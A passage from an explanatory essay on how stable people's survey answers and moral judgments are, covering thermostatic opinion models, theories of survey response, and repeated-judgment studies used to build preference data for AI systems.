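Such figures can't show that a public's average opinion has stayed the same, because the correlation would not change if everyone became equally more hostile to immigration. Kustov and colleagues therefore check the averages separately. Their panels end in 2018 at the latest, before the large swing in Gallup's figures. To reconcile that swing with the stability in the panels, we have to look at what Gallup asks people.

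### Whether policy moved first

Gallup asks whether people want more or less immigration than there is now. The answer depends on what they want and on what they are getting. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien put this in a simple formula:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy that the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the public's answer when asked whether it wants more or less. Suppose P* stays at 60. When P is 50, R is +10 and people ask for more. If the government then raises P to 70, R becomes −10 and people ask for less, although nobody has changed their mind. The public behaves like a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off as the room gets colder or warmer while its setting stays the same.

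Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested the idea on American views of government spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured R as the percentage of people who said the government was spending too little minus the percentage who said too much. When Congress raised the defence budget by 1 per cent after inflation, R fell by about 2.7 points. For five social programmes, it fell by only 0.18 points for each 1 per cent rise in total social spending. People hardly responded to the budgets of particular social programmes, except perhaps welfare, and Wlezien suspects they rarely heard about those budgets. The thermostat only works if people know roughly what the government is doing. In Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka report that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good indication of this.

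P* can change too. In Wlezien's data, support for more defence spending rose when Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union grew, even after allowing for changes in the budget. Surveys of this kind record only R, so an analyst has to measure P separately and look for other evidence about P*. The city could ask residents what the charge should be, as well as whether it should go up or down.

Even a yes-or-no question can hide a change in policy. If the city had raised the charge from $5 to $8 just before month 4, residents who were always willing to pay up to $6 would have switched from "keep" to "suspend". Their new answer is accurate guidance about the new price, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as fickle or to average it with the old one. In the example with level 60, the average of +10 and −10 is zero, which wrongly implies that people are content with a policy of 70.

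The thermostat explains at least part of the American swing on immigration. Kustov (2024), in *Why Americans have reversed their thinking on immigration*, attributes the turn against immigration after 2020 partly to voters reacting against President Biden's policies, as they had earlier reacted against President Trump's. Kustov also cites heavier media coverage and record arrivals at the border. The reversal after 2024 fits this pattern. Support for hiring "significantly more" border agents fell from 76 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, after Trump returned to office and stepped up enforcement. Over the same period, the share of Republicans who wanted less immigration fell from 88 to 48 per cent. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* suggests that some Republicans felt the government was now dealing with the problem.

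Guenther's *Trump Closed the Representation Gap on Immigration* also provides some numerical support. It compares Gallup's answers with estimates of net unauthorised immigration a year earlier. The correlation is 0.68, but it comes from only 11 yearly observations, and the plausible range runs from 0.13 to 0.91.

However, the model can fit almost any result if an analyst can simply assume that P* stayed the same. Gallup also asks whether immigration is a good or a bad thing for the country today, a question that doesn't refer to the current level. The share who said "good" fell from 77 per cent in 2020 to 64 per cent in 2024, then rose to 79 per cent in 2025. This swing was about half as large as the one in the question about levels, but one would expect very little change if only P had moved. People may also have been reacting to Trump personally, a possibility that Taylor (2025) examines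 in *A Trump effect on immigration policy attitudes?*.

### Steady averages and wavering individuals

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied decades of American polls and found "a remarkable degree of stability in America's collective policy preferences". Individuals' answers are much less steady. *Is Public Opinion Stable?* (Druckman and Leeper, 2011) offers three explanations for the difference.

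Page and Shapiro found that collective opinion is more stable than studies of individuals suggest. One reason is that random errors cancel in the average. Another is that pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues, on which people have firm opinions, while researchers who study individuals often choose obscure issues because they want to see opinions change. Their finding may therefore be a poor guide to opinion on a new traffic charge that residents have hardly thought about.

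The remaining explanation is that people hear opposing messages whose effects cancel out. Druckman and Leeper illustrate this with an experiment on the Patriot Act, an American law that expanded surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Participants read arguments about terrorism, civil liberties or both, and gave their opinions twice, about ten days apart. Those whom the researchers had led to form weak opinions moved towards whichever argument they had read most recently. But similar numbers had read each side, so their average on a seven-point scale was 4.40 the first time and 4.38 the second. If everyone had read the same argument last, the average would have moved too. After a widely reported accident, most of what residents hear about the charge may favour the same side.

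Participants with strong opinions kept them and rejected the opposing argument when they read it later. But the first argument they read had shaped those opinions, so the stability of their opinions partly reflected which side they had read first. Average opinion can therefore stay steady even if people haven't considered both sides.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, and on yes-or-no questions even random mistakes can distort the total. Suppose 70 per cent of residents support the charge but one respondent in five ticks the wrong box. The survey will record 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent support, because more supporters than opponents tick the wrong box. If the previous month's survey had a clearer form and an error rate of one in twenty, it would have recorded 68 per cent. The city would see a six-point fall, more than the margin for chance, even though only the form had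 changed.

### Swings that last

A large change in public opinion can still be real. In Gallup's series, 6 per cent of Americans wanted more immigration in 1993 and 65 per cent wanted less. By June 2026 the figures were 31 and 29 per cent. The share who called immigration a good thing also rose, from 62 per cent in June 2001 to 73 per cent in 2026, so a change in policy probably doesn't fully explain the shift. Kustov and colleagues also contrast their findings with attitudes to LGBT people, which were stable for a long time and then changed in many rich democracies.

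Lasting changes can also begin with a shock. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 41 per cent in June 2001 to 58 per cent in October, a month after the attacks of 11 September. Some of the increase soon faded, but every reading until the end of 2005 was above the June figure, and the share only fell below 41 per cent in 2006. An analyst who treated the October result as a passing alarm would have been partly right, but opinion took more than four years to return to its earlier level. Support for the traffic charge recovered within two months of its fall, but the city could not have known in month 4 that it would.

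## Reading changes in one person's answers

If an agent acts for one resident who supported the traffic charge in month 3 and opposes it in month 4, it has to work out what the reversal means. People's survey answers often change within months. In 1980, interviewers twice asked the same Americans, six months apart, whether their country should try hard to get along with Russia. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, sorted the answers into four groups: cooperate, get tougher, in the middle and unsure. Only about half of the people were in the same group both times, compared with the roughly 30 per cent expected by chance. About 13 per cent switched sides, and the other changes were into or out of the middle and unsure groups.

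Two interviews can't show whether these people changed their minds for good. Zaller and Feldman say longer panels strongly suggest that almost all such instability is random fluctuation. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued about what causes this instability.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that many people have no view to report. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the public lacked meaningful beliefs even about long-running political controversies, and politely picked an answer almost at random when interviewed. He estimated that about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected from coin tosses. Among members of Congress, he expected eighteen in twenty. In its simplest form, his model divides the public into people with perfectly steady views and people who answer at random. If the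 agent's user is in the random group, neither answer reflects a view about the charge, and averaging them won't help.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have steady views, but ambiguous questions measure them badly. A resident might support a charge at rush hour and oppose one at weekends. If a survey asks only about "the charge", they have to guess which one it refers to, and may guess differently next time. After Achen corrected statistically for this kind of error, opinions looked much more stable. If he is right, every answer contains some information about a person's view, so the agent should collect several and average them.

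Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, supported Achen's side by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Suppose half of the variation in answers to a single question comes from error, and the errors in different questions are unrelated. Averaging four questions then cuts the error's share to a fifth, and averaging 25 cuts it to about 4 per cent. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that stability rose steadily as they added questions and could approach that of party identification, one of the most stable things surveys measure. But such an average describes a broad leaning, and a resident can consistently favour public transport and still have no view about this particular charge.

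Zaller and Feldman reject Converse and Achen's assumption that someone with a real opinion has only one. They think most people have a mix of *considerations*, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other. People answer a question by averaging the considerations they happen to recall, and they are more likely to recall ones they have thought about recently. One participant, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher may well have believed in both months that schools were in crisis and that the government was too big.

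### How sampling produces reversals

Suppose the agent's user has six considerations in favour of the charge and four against, and bases each survey answer on one of them, drawn at random. The chance of supporting the charge and then opposing it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the chance of the opposite reversal is the same. The user will therefore contradict their previous answer 48 per cent of the time, although their views have not changed.

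A user who recalls more considerations gives steadier answers. If five of the ten come to mind and the majority decides, the user contradicts the previous answer about 39 per cent of the time, but this never happens if all ten come to mind. Zaller and Feldman therefore expect steadier answers from people who follow politics, and on subjects close to everyday life.

News can also change the answers without changing the mix. Suppose the accident in month 4 makes one of the four opposing considerations, that drivers avoid the charge by speeding down side streets, five times as likely to come to mind as any of the others. The chance that the user supports the charge falls from 6 in 10 to 6 in 14, or 43 per cent. If every resident had the same mix, support across the city would drop steeply and then recover as the accident faded from memory. An average over several months would be a better guide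 to these residents' views than the latest answer, unless the accident had also given them a new consideration.

Zaller and Feldman tried to observe considerations directly in a survey of 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom answered again in June. Interviewers asked some respondents, just after each answer, what had been on their minds, and had the others talk about each question before answering it. Zaller and Feldman (1987) report in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* that about 45 per cent of those who talked first gave reasons on both sides of an issue within a single interview, and about two-thirds did so over both interviews.

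People with mixed reasons also changed their answers more. On whether the government should guarantee jobs, 91 per cent of those whose reasons all pointed one way gave the same answer in both months, compared with half of those whose reasons were evenly split. The pattern was similar on the other issues, though the evenly split group had only about seven people on most questions. But the mix of reasons in a single interview predicted almost nothing about whether a person's answer would change. The teacher, for example, sounded certain both times. An agent that talks to its user once and hears no doubt therefore learns little about whether the user's answer will change.

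Talking through a question first didn't make people's answers steadier, contrary to the prediction that it would by bringing more considerations to mind. Among the people who knew least about politics, the correlation between the two months' answers on job guarantees was 0.45 for those who talked first and 0.68 for those who answered straight away. The comparison is flawed because only the second group heard an explicit option to say they had no interest in the issue, which removed many people with weak opinions. But experiments by the psychologist Tim Wilson and colleagues have found that explaining an attitude can make the attitude people report a less reliable guide, perhaps because they think of reasons that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings. AI interviewers constantly ask for reasons, so a designer shouldn't assume that a longer conversation produces a steadier answer.

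### Separating error from change with three surveys

An analyst can use three surveys of the same people to estimate how much of the change in their answers is temporary. This method and the comparison of Dutch answers after one year and after nine both assume that real change adds up over a longer gap while random error doesn't.

Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between people's answers in the first and second surveys, and define *r*₂₃ and *r*₁₃ in the same way. *Reliability*, written ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in people's underlying views. *Stability*, written *s*, is the correlation between those underlying views in one survey and the next. Then

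*r*₁₂ = ρ*s*₁₂,  *r*₂₃ = ρ*s*₂₃  and  *r*₁₃ = ρ*s*₁₂*s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

ρ = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

If the correlations are 0.56 between neighbouring surveys and 0.50 between the first and third, reliability is 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.50, or about 0.63. Stability between neighbouring surveys is 0.56 / 0.63, or about 0.89. On these figures, most of the movement in people's answers was temporary and their underlying views changed slowly, although the raw correlation of 0.56 made them look changeable.

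The method depends on several assumptions:

- The question is equally reliable in every survey.
- Errors are unrelated to people's views and to the errors in other surveys. People who remember last month's answer and repeat it break this assumption. If memory raised the two neighbouring correlations from 0.56 to 0.62, the formula would give a reliability of 0.77 and a stability of 0.81, which is too little error and too much change.
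- Views in the third survey depend on views in the first only through views in the second. Residents who take fright and then return to their old opinion break this one. Correlations of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60 would imply a stability of 1.2, which is impossible and so at least warns the analyst. In milder cases there is no warning, and a month of real fear goes into the estimate as error.

The results also describe a group, so an agent can't tell from a reliability of 0.63 whether its own user is one of those who changed.

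Even when all the assumptions hold, the formula can't identify the source of the temporary variation. Suppose residents are evenly divided on a question, and three-quarters of them give the same answer a month later. Converse's model fits if half of them have fixed views and the other half answer at random each time. Achen's fits if everyone has a fixed view and ticks the wrong box about 15 per cent of the time. Zaller and Feldman's fits if everyone answers from a single consideration and about 85 per cent of each person's considerations favour one side. All three produce a correlation of 0.5 between any two surveys, so the formula returns a reliability of 0.5 and perfect stability in each case.

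A fourth survey helps a little to distinguish the models. The coin-tossing model predicts that about 19 per cent of residents will split their four answers two and two, while the other two models predict about 9 per cent. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) reports that the results of models fitted to real four-survey panels match Converse's and Zaller's accounts better than pure measurement error.

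Experiments can separate Achen's account from Zaller and Feldman's. If answers vary because of random error in reading the question, as Achen argues, there is no reason for them to move in a particular direction when an interviewer first mentions something else. If people answer from what is on their minds, as Zaller and Feldman argue, the earlier mention should shift their answers, most of all when their feelings are mixed. Zaller and Feldman cite a study in which an earlier question shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important, but didn't shift other people's answers at all.

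### Knowing where the parties stand

Freeder and colleagues asked whose answers stay the same. If vague questions cause most of the instability, averaging answers to several questions should make everyone's results more stable, but if people's opinions are themselves unstable, averaging should help much less for people who have nothing to anchor their opinions.

One study used American and British panel surveys conducted between 1972 and 2016 that asked people for their own views and where the parties or candidates stood. It counted people as knowing the positions on an issue if they placed the two sides in the right order in both surveys. On scales made from four economic questions, the correlation between a person's earlier and later scores averaged 0.82 among people who got all four issues right and 0.34 among those who got none right. Using four questions instead of one raised the correlation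 for the whole sample by only about 0.18, and hardly raised it for people who knew none of the positions.

Vague questions could still be part of the explanation if they confuse uninformed people more than others. Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers across issues. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side on issues where they knew the positions than on issues where they didn't, so general carelessness can't explain the difference. But when people knew their party's position and disagreed with it, their answers still fluctuated widely on most issues, except for a few familiar ones such as abortion and marijuana.

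Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on a typical issue. Their estimate relies mainly on economic questions and counts views as stable if they pass a threshold. In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, Freeze and Montgomery (2015) also combined several questions, using American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. They found a "surprising degree of preference stability" in all three periods, among both more and less sophisticated people. This finding is hard to reconcile fully with Freeder and colleagues' estimate, but it has the same limitation as Ansolabehere and colleagues' finding. Combining questions removes temporary variation whatever its source, so a stable score can't show that each answer expressed a settled opinion.

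### Whether steady opinions reflect people's values

Many researchers have cared about stability because they took it as a sign that an opinion rests on something deeper. The proposal to count lasting preferences as interests makes the same assumption. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, found only one earlier study that had tested it directly, with 301 residents of a small American city, and set out to test it on a much larger scale.

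Dias used a German panel and a Dutch panel. The German one had 21,243 participants, 43 policy questions and 20 surveys between 2017 and 2021. The Dutch one had 1,321 participants, 11 policy questions and 10 surveys between 2013 and 2023. When participants joined either panel, they answered questions about their basic values by saying how similar they were to each of the imaginary people described to them. Dias concentrated on two broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Self-transcendence* is concern for the welfare of others and for nature. *Conservation* is attachment to security, order and tradition.

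To match values to issues, Dias reviewed earlier studies and kept only the links that appeared consistently. People high in self-transcendence tend to support immigration and redistribution, for example, and people high in conservation tend to support defence spending and strict policies on crime. Dias counted an opinion as "principled" if it was on the side that the person's value predicted. For someone high in self-transcendence, agreeing that asylum should be easier to obtain was principled and disagreeing was unprincipled. Dias then checked whether each person gave the same answer in the next survey, or at least stayed on the same side. The surveys were on average about seven months apart in Germany and thirteen in the Netherlands.

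Principled opinions were only somewhat more stable. In Germany, people repeated exactly the same answer 54.1 per cent of the time when their opinion was principled and 51.2 per cent when it wasn't. The difference was larger for staying on the same side. In the Netherlands, people did so 84.4 per cent of the time when their opinion was principled and 70.7 per cent when it wasn't. That gap of nearly 14 points is about half the one Converse found between ordinary citizens and members of Congress.

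Agreement with one's party made a much bigger difference. Dias took a party's position to be the view held by most of its supporters who had one. These are the German results for staying on the same side, after allowing for age, education, political interest and how extreme the opinion was:

| Comparison | Difference in stability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fits own values or not, among people who disagree with their party | 6.6 |
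| Fits own values or not, among people who agree with their party | 2.3 |
| Agrees with party or not, among opinions that conflict with own values | 25.8 |
| Agrees with party or not, among opinions that fit own values | 21.5 |

The Dutch panel showed the same pattern. The pattern also held among the most educated people, the most politically interested and those to whom the value mattered most. Dias measured values only once per person, but the results were similar for people aged 40 to 60, whose values change least.

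Dias suggests one reason why values do so little to steady opinions. A German who cares about security may support higher defence spending, then oppose a further rise after a large increase or when Russia starts to arm in response. Much as in Wlezien's thermostatic model, this person's opinion changes with circumstances while their values stay the same.

### What the party effect might mean

Dias considers the results more consistent with "partisan mimicry", in which people copy their party's leaders. That part of the argument is weaker than the finding about values, because measurement error alone can make people who agree with their party look much more consistent than people who don't. Suppose 80 per cent of a party's supporters favour a policy and 20 per cent oppose it, nobody copies the leaders or changes their mind, and everyone ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Of those whose first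 answer matches the majority, 88 per cent will give it again. Of those whose first answer goes against the majority, only 65 per cent will, because nearly a third of those first answers were mistakes. The gap is 22 points, about as large as the one Dias found.

The same thing happens with values, but less so, because values predict opinions less well than party does. If 60 per cent of people held the opinion that fitted their value, the same error rate would produce a gap of about 6 points. Error could therefore explain some of the party effect and some of the small values effect. It could also make people who disagreed with their party in Freeder and colleagues' study look more erratic than they were. Dias's measurement checks deal mainly with errors in measuring values, which is a separate problem.

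People may also choose a party because it shares their values, in which case agreeing with it is a sign of those values. Evans and Neundorf, in *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, followed British people from 1991 to 2007 and found that their values about equality and government intervention were more stable than their party loyalties. Those values influenced later party loyalty far more than party loyalty influenced later values. Dias's partial answer is that political values like these are so close to policy opinions that politicians can shape both. The two broader values Dias used differed only slightly between supporters of different parties in Germany, and modestly in the Netherlands, but they can't capture everything that might draw someone to a party. Zaller later revised his theory to make room for attitudes that political elites find harder to shape.

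Even people who copy their party may have a good reason. Someone with little time to study transport policy might trust a party that has served them well before, as they would trust a doctor. Their steady answer is then evidence of whom they trust, and only indirectly of how the charge would affect them.

How Dias matches values to issues is also open to question. Dias counts an opinion as principled if people who share the person's value usually hold it, but that doesn't show that the opinion serves the value. For instance, the review links self-transcendence with opposition to nuclear power, based on one study. Someone who supports nuclear power because they care about the climate would count as unprincipled.

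At best, these replies show that some steady opinions rest on values or on reasonable trust, but a record of answers can't show which ones, so the replies don't restore stability as a sign of real interests. Giving extra weight to steady answers could also change the outcome considerably. Suppose 300 residents always oppose the charge because their party does, and the other 700 each have six considerations in favour and four against, and answer from one of them at random. A single survey would find 42 per cent support. Giving the steady opponents double weight would reduce that to 32 per cent. Surveying everyone for many months and counting the side each person took more often would instead find 70 per cent support.

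### Who changes their mind

Weighting people by how steady their answers are would also favour some groups over others. James Dennison studied ten years of the British Election Study's panel, whose members were asked the same question about immigration up to 16 times. According to his summary for the Migration Policy Centre, he measured each person's volatility as the standard deviation of their answers to the same question, covering about 71,500 people on immigration. He applied the same measure to redistribution, European integration, environmentalism, capital punishment and Scottish independence.

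People who distrusted others, were willing to consider opposing arguments, or tolerated uncertainty tended to be more volatile. According to *The psychology of political attitudinal volatility*, the resulting article, people who were older, male, better educated or from richer households tended to be less volatile. A rule that discounted changeable answers would therefore reduce the influence of women, younger and poorer people, and people who are open to argument. The article also links "lower partisanship" with less volatility. Read literally, that is hard to reconcile with Dias's finding that agreement with a party steadies opinions, although strength of party loyalty differs from agreement on one issue.

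The standard deviation can't distinguish wavering from a lasting change of mind. On a scale from 0 to 10, a resident who answers 4, 6, 4, 6 and one who answers 4, 4, 6, 6 have the same standard deviation. The first may be drawing on mixed considerations, while the second may have learned something halfway through. An agent can use the order of the answers to tell these patterns apart, but four answers are weak evidence of a lasting change, since someone who wavers at random between 4 and 6 will produce the second pattern one time in sixteen.

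## Repeating moral questions used to train AI

Researchers who want an AI system to reflect people's moral views often ask people to choose between pairs of cases. For example, they describe two hypothetical kidney patients, ask which should get the only available kidney, and fit a model to many such choices. Most collect each person's choices in a single session, so they can't tell how many of those choices the person would repeat a week later. In a few studies, the same people have judged the same cases more than once.

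In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people judge six dilemmas in which one person dies so that five can live, then judge them again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, reports two small studies of kidney allocation, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs were repeated in every session. They departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on controversial pairs, and about 1 per cent of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Accidental choices probably explain few of the reversals, because participants in the larger study had to confirm every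 choice and changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. Participants also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, so they don't seem to have been careless.

### The five-session study

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of these who completed at least three of the five sessions, and only 132 completed all five.

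Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Participants saw eight facts about each patient: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, past drinking, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients in a new order each time. In two of these pairs, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. In another two, two facts favoured one patient, two favoured the other and the remaining four were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient.

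*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that went to the patient they chose most often. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a stability of 80 per cent and an instability of 20 per cent. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent, and was lowest for pairs where seven facts favoured the same patient. People who tossed a coin each time would average about 38 per cent over ten showings, rather than 50 per cent, because chance would usually lead them to choose one patient more often. An instability of 20 per cent is therefore roughly halfway between perfect consistency and guessing.

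Keswani and colleagues also estimated how difficult each pair was for each person. They used the person's other choices to work out how much weight each fact carried, gave both patients a score, and treated a pair as difficult if the scores were close. People were less stable on difficult pairs. They were also less stable if they relied on more facts or took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that instability is more than random noise, but the link with difficulty doesn't establish that, since noise matters most in close calls. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between pairs that they use here, the chance of choosing patient A is

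1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where *d* is A's score minus B's. Someone whose weights never changed would choose A 88 per cent of the time if *d* were 2, but only 62 per cent of the time if it were 0.5.

Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs. To compare how people decided across whole sessions, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices on 10,000 new random pairs. *Model stability* measures how often the two models agree, after a correction for chance:

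(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

Sixty answers are few for fitting a model, so two models of the same person can differ even if the person decided in the same way both times. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with simulated people who followed a fixed rule. In their larger study, models of the same simulated person from different sessions agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, without correction for chance. The figure was about 80 per cent for real people, and 73 per cent for models of two different people. More than half of the disagreement between models from a real person's different sessions could therefore have arisen without any change in how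 that person decided.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts at first, then increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Same trend, but from a wider range of facts |
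| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts throughout, and changed their weights considerably |

"Unstable" here means only less stable than about half of the participants. Participants who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those who were unstable only on the repeated pairs, perhaps because they gave each case less thought.

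AI models predicted unstable people's choices less accurately. One method trained a small neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers left out of training. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Another method trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers combined. The difference between the same two groups was only 5 percentage points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. For people who were unstable on both measures, networks trained on a single session also tended to do worse the further ahead they predicted.

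Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person chooses patient A 80 per cent of the time when a question is repeated, even a perfect model of their views would fail to predict the other 20 per cent. The answers used to test a model are as noisy as those used to train it, so we can't tell from a high error rate whether the model is wrong about the person's views or the person has wavered.

The figures may also not carry over to real decisions about kidneys. Two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful or more interested. All of them were lay people judging invented patients. Doctors or real patients might be more consistent, or might waver over different cases. The sessions ran for up to two weeks, and people who completed all five took about eight days on average. That is long enough to show wavering,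 but too short to show many of the changes that come with new experiences or a new stage of life.

### Fatigue or a view taking shape

In both groups with stable answers, people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. A participant might consider years of life, dependents and waiting time in the first session, but only years of life by the fourth. They may be tired of judging patients and have found a shortcut, in which case an AI should learn from the first session, when they considered all three. Or practice may have taught them that years of life are what they really care about, which would make the fourth session the better guide. Keswani and colleagues regard both explanations as possible and argue that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show which is right because they don't include people's reasons for changing. Giving recent answers more weight in training would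 help if the person's view had taken shape, but do harm if they were tired.

The study has a little more evidence on this. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. In the groups with stable answers, these ratings differed most from the weights the researchers had inferred from people's choices, probably because people said they had used more facts than their choices reflected. One would expect this if tired participants took shortcuts they wouldn't endorse. But people may also describe their own decisions inaccurately. The difference was also only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the facts instead of rating them. A better test would be to invite people back for a short session after a rest and see whether they started using the neglected facts again.

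Until someone runs such a test, developers have little reason to prefer training data from the people who answer most consistently, since some of them may only be using a shortcut to finish sooner.

Some reversals may not be inconsistent. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that people can care about the overall pattern of decisions as well as each case. Someone who wants parents and childless patients to receive equal numbers of kidneys can't say who should get this one without knowing who got the other kidneys. If they make different assumptions about those recipients on Monday and Thursday, they may give different answers while holding the same principle.

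### What individual reversals do to a group result

Opposite reversals can cancel out in a group's total, but random mistakes still shrink a majority, as they did when residents ticked the wrong box in the traffic survey. Suppose a share *p* of the group truly favours patient A, and everyone misreports their view with probability *q*. Measured support for A is then

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

If 60 per cent of people favour A, the rest favour B, and everyone misreports 15 per cent of the time, then 51 + 6 = 57 per cent of answers will favour A. A's lead over B shrinks from 20 points to 14. In general, a misreporting rate of *q* multiplies the lead by 1 − 2*q*, so errors of this kind don't reverse the majority by themselves unless people misreport more than half the time.

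Reporting errors do make it easier for chance to reverse the majority. With a true majority of 60 per cent and a random sample of 1,000 people, B will almost never come out ahead. With a true majority of 53 per cent, B comes out ahead about 3 per cent of the time if everyone reports correctly, and about 9 per cent of the time if each person has a 15 per cent chance of misreporting. The survey would need about twice as many people to make up for the errors.

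One of Boerstler and colleagues' cases was about this close. Patient A would gain ten years of life and had one elderly dependent, while patient B would gain twenty years and had none. A received 52.9 per cent of the choices. The researchers argue that the high instability on this case, about 14 per cent, makes it hard to be certain that people actually preferred A. But if errors were equally likely in both directions, correcting for them would raise A's share to 54 per cent. A stronger reason for doubt is that only 52 people answered.

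One side's supporters may make more errors than the other's. Suppose A's supporters misreport their preference 23 per cent of the time and B's supporters only 3 per cent. The average error rate is still 15 per cent, but A's true support of 60 per cent is measured as 47 per cent, and surveying more people won't correct this.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. People had scored how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the requests.

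The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may leave the people with the most severe views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the resulting AI.

### What a designer should collect

A designer can't estimate how often people contradict themselves without asking some questions more than once. People also contradict themselves on questions that aren't moral dilemmas. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 per cent of the comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one reply much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few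 for a precise estimate.

Repeating questions both within a session and across sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did, helps distinguish real changes of mind from wavering. Only real change builds up over time, so if reversals are much more common between sessions than within one, some people may have changed their minds. Repetition also reduces error. If people misreport 15 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three answers will be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, measured support for A would rise from 57 to 59 per cent.

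Designers should also ask people for the reasons behind their choices. In their interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues included two of the cases on which Boerstler's participants had often changed their answers. Four people changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while explaining their views. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then decided that they might indicate quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them wanted to know more about the patients. A record of choices alone would have left out these doubts and changes of mind. Explaining an attitude can change what people report, so a system should record the choice before asking for the reason.

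People also need a way to say that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si reexamined the transcripts of these 20 interviews and found hesitation, self-correction or other signs of indecision in 18. They then simulated a program that estimates how much weight a person gives to each of five facts. With moderate indecision and 100 questions, the program's error was 0.16 when the simulated people had to choose (the maximum possible error is 2). The error rose to 0.34 when the program ignored undecided answers, and fell to 0.014 when it used them. Undecided answers help because they show that the reasons on each side nearly balance, or that none of them matters much. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might also choose "undecided" to save effort.

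Finally, people should be able to review their contradictory answers and explain them, much as Low and colleagues propose asking Habermolt's users why they rewrote an opinion. A person may have made a mistake or changed their mind. When comparing two patients, they may also have found both equally deserving, in which case the system should record a tie, or assumed different things about the patients each time, in which case the question needs more detail.

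*PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions each had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and invited them to make changes. Ninety-two per cent agreed that the old text still represented their preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in the original project, the same person's scores for nearly identical chatbot exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 about a fifth of the time. Broad principles may well be steadier than individual ratings, but it is also easier to agree with an old answer on the screen than to give it again unprompted. A system should therefore ask the question again before showing people their earlier answers.

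## Testing whether the question or the system produced the answer

Repeating a question shows whether people's answers are stable, but not whether the wording influenced them, because the same wording will influence them the same way each time. Likewise, an AI interviewer that always explains the traffic charge in the same terms could get steady answers that depend heavily on the explanation. To detect either kind of influence, the city has to change the wording or the explanation for a randomly chosen group of people and see whether their answers differ from everyone else's.

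### The same facts in different words

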